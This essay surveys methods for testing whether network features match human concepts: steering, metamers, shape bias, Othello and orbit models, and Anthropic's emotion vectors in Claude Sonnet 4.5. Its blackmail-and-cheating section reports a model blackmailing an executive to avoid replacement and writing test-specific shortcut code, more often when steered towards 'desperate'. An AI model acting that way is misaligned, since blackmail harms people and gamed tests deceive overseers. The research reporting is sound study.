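The low steering scores matter to people who want to control models, but they don't show that the models lack the concepts. A model can have a good concept of baseball even if it is hard to make it mention baseball in a recipe. In the last two rows, choosing a feature that detects the concept much better did not improve steering, which fits the finding that detectors and promoters are usually different features.

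Part of the problem was the choice of features. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on output, steering scores improved two- to threefold. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts instead of a language model's descriptions. Steering with these features scored close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark, though prompting still did better.

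How well steering works also depends on the kind of concept. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, scored from 0 to 100. Steering did slightly better than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Imitating Curie requires facts about her life, which one added direction may not supply. As steering got stronger, the target behaviour usually increased and then declined. The steered replies were also less relevant (44.0) than those of the two prompted models (78.6 and 82.4).

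A result from one model may not hold for another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that success also varies with the prompt, the dataset and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works more reliably when the differences within the example pairs used to build a direction point the same way. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not correspond to anything the model uses.

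Side effects of steering can be hard to find. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models along a direction meant to stop them from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models stayed fluent, kept their general abilities and still mostly refused harmful requests in ordinary tests, but they refused less reliably when the harmful requests came in an unfamiliar form. The direction separated needless refusals from justified ones only for inputs like those used to build it.

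### Inputs that a network treats as the same

A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, although the two are physically different. Psychologists call such pairs metamers, and neural networks have them too. If a neuron adds the brightness of two pixels, the inputs [9, 1] and [5, 5] produce the same activity, and any later computation that depends only on that neuron will treat them identically.

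Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for ten vision networks. To make each one, they recorded a network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. The later stages also responded almost identically, and the network put both images in the same category. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should have been able to recognise the new image too.

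People chose among 16 categories for each image. They recognised metamers from the early stages fairly well, but did barely better than chance with those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people chose from 793 words. Changing the networks' training or design reduced the problem but never eliminated it. Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that others don't. The failure occurred even in three networks that had ranked among the top four at predicting brain responses.

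A unit labelled "dog" may respond equally to dogs and to patterns that nobody would call a dog, which is an extreme form of the disjunction problem. A defender could reply that such patterns almost never occur naturally, so the label may still be accurate for photographs. Researchers also can't run the same test on people, because they can't record every neuron in a person's visual system and generate images to match. *MAME* describes a way to search for metamers using people's responses as feedback. Even if people recognised all of a network's metamers, the network might still respond to things that people ignore, such as the direction of the light.

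### Texture against shape

An older test makes two properties of an image conflict. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane with a surface made from clocks. People usually named the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 favour the texture 70–80% of the time. Researchers summarise the result as

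shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of images that a network classifies by shape and by texture.

The shape-bias ratio doesn't show how many images a network recognises. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Researchers also usually limit the network's answers to a few categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed every category the networks could output, standard convolutional networks named the shape for only 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, so most answers matched neither.

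The images are also a problem. People agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes (0.29 versus 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they may have chosen shapes partly because they couldn't tell what the textures were. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline.

Some networks now behave differently from others on the same kind of test, so bad images probably don't fully explain the difference between people and networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard networks still relied mainly on texture, while networks that had also learned from language relied much more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found a similar effect from training that imitates how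 children's vision develops. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that neural networks in general see textures, but a researcher who labels a feature "dog" still needs to check whether it is responding to the texture of fur.

### Othello boards and planetary orbits

If a network has a concept, it should be able to use that concept for more than one purpose. A strong test of this is to change the network's representation of a situation and check whether its decisions change accordingly.

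Othello is a board game in which players take turns to place discs, and discs change colour when trapped between two of the opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it a picture of the board. A probe could read the position of the discs from the network's activity. When the researchers edited the activity to match a different position, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. The network outputs only the names of squares, so the edit can't have worked by promoting words about discs.

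Simple probes that looked for black and white discs had done badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Simple probes worked with these labels, and adding a vector to the network's activity was enough to change the board represented there. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since recovered the board from seven language models trained on Othello, with accuracy of up to 99%.

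Predicting orbits gave a different result. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted them very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, to find out what it would assume about the rest. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

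where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the model had relied on this law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to predict forces. Instead, the equation that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and compares the model's success to Kepler's, since Kepler described the shape of orbits without Newton's explanation of them.

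Predicting legal moves is hard without keeping track of the board, but a network can predict an orbit by extending a smooth curve, without any idea of force. The orbit test also measures what a model learns easily from a few examples, so it could miss a concept that the model has but doesn't apply during the extra training. The model was specialised, so the result is little evidence of whether a chatbot that has learned from physics textbooks has a concept of gravity. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this kind of test also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure.

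### When a feature passes one test and fails another

Steering and ablation give evidence about causal role, while metamers and conflicting images mainly give evidence about reference, because they show which things the network groups together. Tests on new tasks also examine causal role, across a wider range of situations, and give some evidence about conception. For example, the orbit model seems to lack the beliefs about force that are part of a physicist's conception of an orbit.

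If steering works but people can't recognise the feature's metamers, the network may use the feature much as people use the concept, but apply it to the wrong things. A monitor based on that feature could raise false alarms on strange inputs. If people do recognise the metamers but ablating the feature changes nothing, the network may detect the property without using it, or may have another way to produce the same behaviour. A feature that works on familiar tasks but not on related ones may be a narrow substitute for the concept, like a truth probe that fails on sentences containing "not".

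A "deception" feature might make a model understate a car's mileage in a sales test but have no effect on whether it bluffs at poker. Developers could then reasonably use the feature to monitor the model for deception in sales, and look for a different one before trusting the model at poker.

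## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested by every criterion

Most studies described so far test features in only one or two ways. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) applies nearly every kind of test to one set of features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download.

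### Making an emotion vector

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "droopy". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so one story about a nervous athlete describes sweaty palms and pacing outside the coach's office.

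They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m_e is the average for emotion e and m is the average across all the emotions, the raw vector is

v_e = m_e − m

Every emotion has stories on the same topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the topics contribute. To remove other irrelevant patterns, the researchers recorded the model's activity on dialogues with no emotional content. They found the main directions along which this activity varied, p₁, p₂ and so on, keeping enough of them to account for half the variance. They then took those directions out of each vector:

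v′_e = v_e − Σ (v_e · p_k) p_k

For example, suppose the average activity is [5, 3] for "afraid", [4, 1] for "sad" and [0, 2] for "happy". The overall average is [3, 2], so the raw vector for "afraid" is [2, 1]. If neutral dialogues vary only in the second number, the final vector is [2, 0].

An emotion vector therefore represents what distinguishes one emotion from the others, and could miss what all emotions have in common. It also reflects what Claude associates with each emotion, because Claude wrote the stories. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended emotion. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write 205,200 new stories to the same design, and judged that 298 of a sample of 300 clearly conveyed the intended emotion.

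### Fear without the word "fear"

To test the vectors on new inputs, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The vectors mostly responded to the messages that suggested their emotions. All 12 messages also activated the "loving" vector, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to reply sympathetically.

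In a more controlled test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers. In another version, where the user feels great and wants more Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active after a dose of 8,000 mg than after 1,000 mg.

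This is good evidence that the vectors don't just detect emotional words. But the user in the second version feels great, and nobody else is afraid. The vector might represent fear, danger, or the concern the model is about to express. Researchers could separate these possibilities with one story about a climber who is calm on a deadly cliff and another about someone terrified of a harmless spider. The "surprised" vector is similarly ambiguous. It became active when a user mentioned an attachment that wasn't there, and the researchers suggest it may respond to any violated assumption.

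Researchers also need to separate an emotion from the topics that usually go with it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) uses short scenes without emotion words and sets each emotion in three topics, so that grief can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. It concludes that detecting that a text is emotional and identifying the emotion can be separable abilities in models.

Hollowell found signs of the same problem after making emotion vectors for the open model Gemma 2 27B and running them on 47,274 documents. Hollowell listed the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 16 vectors with labels such as "frightened" and "scared". The 320 entries included only 72 different activation peaks, and Hollowell compares the group to a single detector for racing hearts. The racing hearts may come partly from the method, because the instructions for the stories asked for physical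 sensations and body language.

The most active token was often uninformative. For 53% of Gemma's vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the", compared with 66% for random directions. The passages around the vectors' most active tokens usually suited the emotion, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and both lists included a patent for a combustion engine.

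The vectors also don't capture part of what people mean by an emotion, since we call someone angry even if they hide it well. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another, and extracted a second set of vectors from them. These "emotion deflection" vectors respond when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't show, and they point in quite different directions from the original ones. When users insulted the model and it answered calmly, the anger-deflection vector was active but the ordinary "angry" vector was not. Someone who relied only on the "angry" vector would miss most concealed anger.

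### Pleasant, unpleasant, calm and intense

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and their arousal (how intense or energetic they are). Joy and contentment both have positive valence, but joy has higher arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the two main directions along which the emotion vectors varied, then compared these with ratings people gave 45 of the emotions in the 1970s. The first direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

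The researchers didn't find this particularly surprising. They expected that a much simpler model of their stories, or even of the emotion words alone, might have a similar structure. Hollowell tested this by averaging Gemma's starting vectors for the words in the stories:

| Correlation with human ratings | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma's starting vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
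| Arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

So the researchers were right about much of the structure. The similarities between all 171 emotions were also already close to those in a later layer (0.88). Arousal is the exception, since Gemma seems to compute it in its layers, but the arousal result is fragile. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

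van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two smaller open models, using only nine stories per emotion. The best correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. For arousal, the best correlations were 0.45 and 0.41 when Gemma had written the stories, but no more than about 0.2 when Apertus had written them. These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best of 30 to 40 layers. The match with valence also appeared in different places. It was strongest in the first half of Gemma-4-E4B and then faded, while in Apertus it was almost absent until the second half.

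Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares 21 emotions across 12 models. Hollowell cites its finding that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to almost nothing.

Still, three other models from two developers have roughly the same valence direction, so this part of the result isn't specific to Claude. But the agreement is very coarse. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so a model could match people on valence and intensity and still confuse fear with anger.

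Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the vectors into ten groups, which do separate fear from anger. Most of the groups make sense, but "amazed" and "awestruck" are grouped with "terrified", and "infatuated" with "ashamed".

### Steering towards bliss

The researchers had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

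To test for a causal effect, they steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities, and used the other half as a control. Steering towards "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had previously chosen equally often between two activities, steering towards "blissful" on one of them would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and steering towards "hostile" would make the model choose it about 15% of the time. Across 35 vectors, those more closely correlated with preference also had larger effects when used for steering (r = 0.85).

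These effects seem to depend mainly on valence, so they are weak evidence that the "blissful" vector means bliss in particular. The preference test also used very strong steering, at 0.5 times the typical size of the model's activity. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the model called it a delightful activity when steered towards "blissful" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in preferences may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was, rather than seeing it in a better light as a person in a good mood might.

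### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The other steering experiments used much smaller changes. In one, the model plays an AI assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. These are the results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with steering at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity:

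| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% with strong steering away to about 10% with strong steering towards it.

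The coding result is more convincing than a model talking about a bridge. When the researchers steered towards "desperate" on the task in the table, the model's reasoning showed no visible emotion, but it wrote a shortcut that only worked for the kinds of list in the tests. A vector that just promoted words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" would be unlikely to do this. Steering away from "calm" produced more obvious signs of emotion, including outbursts in capital letters.

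Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative feeling in general can't explain the effect of "desperate". The deflection vectors had little or no effect. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts.

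People behave in some of these ways, and the researchers conclude that the effects fit what we would expect of the emotions. That conclusion is reasonable for "desperate" and "calm". For the other emotions, an explanation is easy to find after seeing the result. If sadness had increased blackmail, we might have said that sad people have less to lose. A better test would have people predict the effect of each emotion before anyone runs the experiment.

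It would also help to know how much of each effect a random change of the same size would produce. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, made this comparison on a much simpler task, in which two small Qwen models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative. They removed the part of the models' activity that lay along eight emotion vectors, and compared this with removing random directions, adjusted so that both changed the activity by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random ones. On film reviews the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, which could be due to chance.

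Khan and colleagues also steered with a valence direction built from the emotion vectors. It had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, but more than all 50 after they removed patterns found in neutral text. They say that their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. The study shows that the effects of emotion vectors can be modest when researchers control for the size of the change. It doesn't refute the larger study, because its models are much smaller than Claude and classifying tweets is very different from blackmail.

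### Flattery and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained that people tend to remember coincidences and forget misses. When steered towards "loving", it suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition. When steered away from "calm", it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

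The effect of the "loving" vector doesn't quite fit its label. Most people think that someone who loves you will sometimes tell you that you are wrong. The vector seems closer to warmth or approval.

### From human writing to an assistant

The researchers think the model learned its emotion concepts in pre-training, because predicting what a character will do often depends on what the character feels. They compared the model before and after post-training, the later stages in which Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. The pattern of activity along the vectors was similar in both, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones.

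Post-training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before the model's replies, and made "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. For example, when a user called the model basically perfect, the version before post-training said it was flattered, while the version afterward said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The vectors shifted in much the same way for neutral and difficult questions (r = 0.90). The researchers suggest that training pushed the model away from both excessive enthusiasm and hostility.

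This comparison used the same vectors for both versions, so it can't show whether the vectors changed. Hollowell's work partly addresses this, because the Gemma model had only been pre-trained and still had much the same structure. Post-training therefore probably isn't needed to produce emotion vectors, though Gemma isn't an early version of Claude. Neither study followed the vectors through training checkpoints, so we don't know when they form or what simpler features come before them.

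As with other concepts from text, the model probably learned the groupings from human writing without acquiring the mechanism that produces emotions in people.

### Whose emotion is it?

An emotion vector isn't tied to any particular character. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. The vectors' activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotions well (r = 0.87) but was almost unrelated to their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11).

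In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the model processed an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret. It became active again when the model considered how little time it had before the company restricted its access. Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors for early warnings of bad behaviour. A monitor that didn't distinguish the model's desperation from other people's would raise a false alarm at the executive's email.

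To separate the speakers' emotions, the researchers generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's, and the two sets were nearly at right angles. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant. Steering towards "the other speaker is afraid" made the model offer reassurance, while steering towards "the current speaker is afraid" made it plead for help.

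The vectors also respond differently at different layers. In early layers, the "happy" vector responds to the word itself, even in "not feeling happy", but by the later layers its activity in the negated sentence is nearly zero. The vectors' responses to safe and dangerous doses of Tylenol also differ mostly in later layers, once the model has combined the number with its context.

There is less evidence about connections. Activity along the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors correlates with the model's preferences in nearly all layers, but steering with them strongly affects those preferences only in the middle layers. This suggests that some component, perhaps attention, reads the vectors there. Nobody has yet traced that circuit the way others have traced the one for addition.

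### Looking for a mood

The story-based vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the current passage, so the researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new examples of the same kinds, the probe was right 71% to 83% of the time in four situations and 39% in the fifth, where the speaker discussed a neutral topic. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

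The probe then failed on ordinary documents. It activated very weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

A lasting state could still exist in a form the probe couldn't find. A transformer can also look back at earlier text at each step, so it might recompute the relevant emotion each time instead of storing it. In one coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed test and less active when the code passed. That pattern could equally be a mood or a series of fresh responses to a worsening situation.

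### Bodies, moods and self-control

Human emotions involve the body. When a person is frightened, their heart beats faster and their hormones and facial expression change, and some theorists think emotions result from such changes. A language model can describe a racing heart, but it has no body that could react before it identifies a danger.

Human emotions also persist. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the emotion vectors in Claude mostly change with the sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect of a transformer, given how it uses earlier text. That is a fair reason to leave persistence out of the definition of an emotion, but the two processes still differ in this respect.

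People can also regulate their emotions, for instance by taking a walk or looking at a problem differently. The study found something that resembles regulation between speakers. The vector for one speaker's high-arousal emotion tends to be similar to vectors for low-arousal emotions in the other speaker (r = −0.47), as if one were calming the other. There was no such pattern for valence. The researchers warn that the arousal pattern might come from the way Claude wrote the dialogues. It also concerns responding to someone else's emotion rather than managing one's own.

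The deflection vectors seem more likely to represent how people talk when they hide anger than anger that the model is holding back. Steering with them mostly made characters deny an emotion, and it hardly affected blackmail. If the vectors represented anger held back by the model, we might expect strong steering to make blackmail more common.

Scientists know little about emotion in the brain, which limits comparisons with it. Hollowell notes that some psychologists dispute whether valence and arousal are enough to describe emotional experience. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

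### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions. By this they mean that abstract representations of emotion concepts produce "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion". They stress that the term doesn't imply subjective experience and that the mechanisms may be very different from human ones.

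Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. A sceptic could object that an actor who plays a desperate man isn't desperate. The researchers answer that the model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the model does. For example, a model playing an office assistant might actually send a blackmail email.

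This is a good reason to take the vectors seriously, and the term "functional emotion" is useful as long as people remember its definition. Without the definition, the term could easily suggest that the model has a state that does everything an emotion does for a person. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the model represents emotions and that these representations can change its decisions.

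### Is it the same concept?

By the reference criterion, the vectors probably pick out roughly the right families of emotions, such as fear, anger and joy. The evidence that each vector matches its specific label is weaker. The "afraid" vector might also refer to danger, the "surprised" vector might refer to any violated expectation, and the "angry" vector leaves out most concealed anger. Philosophers who think reference requires more than text would still object, as they would if the concept were headaches.

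**Cognitive significance.** Within a model, the vectors for near-synonyms are almost identical. In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, so the model may treat the two words as obviously referring to the same thing, as most people do. None of these experiments can compare the significance of fear for a model with its significance for a person.

Claude's emotion vectors partly match human concepts on the **conception** criterion. They separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions much as people do, but match people less reliably on arousal. Much of this structure is already present in word vectors, and the comparison with people covers only 45 emotions and two dimensions. The comparison also doesn't test what a person knows about fear from having been afraid.

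The causal role of the "desperate" and "calm" vectors matches that of the human concepts better than is the case for most features researchers have studied. Pressure activates the "desperate" vector, and strengthening that vector makes the model more likely to cheat or threaten someone, as desperation might make a person. The rest of the role is missing or unproven, including effects on the body and the way a mood affects a person's response to later events. A person who is desperate during one impossible task may still be desperate when the next one arrives, but nobody has shown that this is true of Claude.
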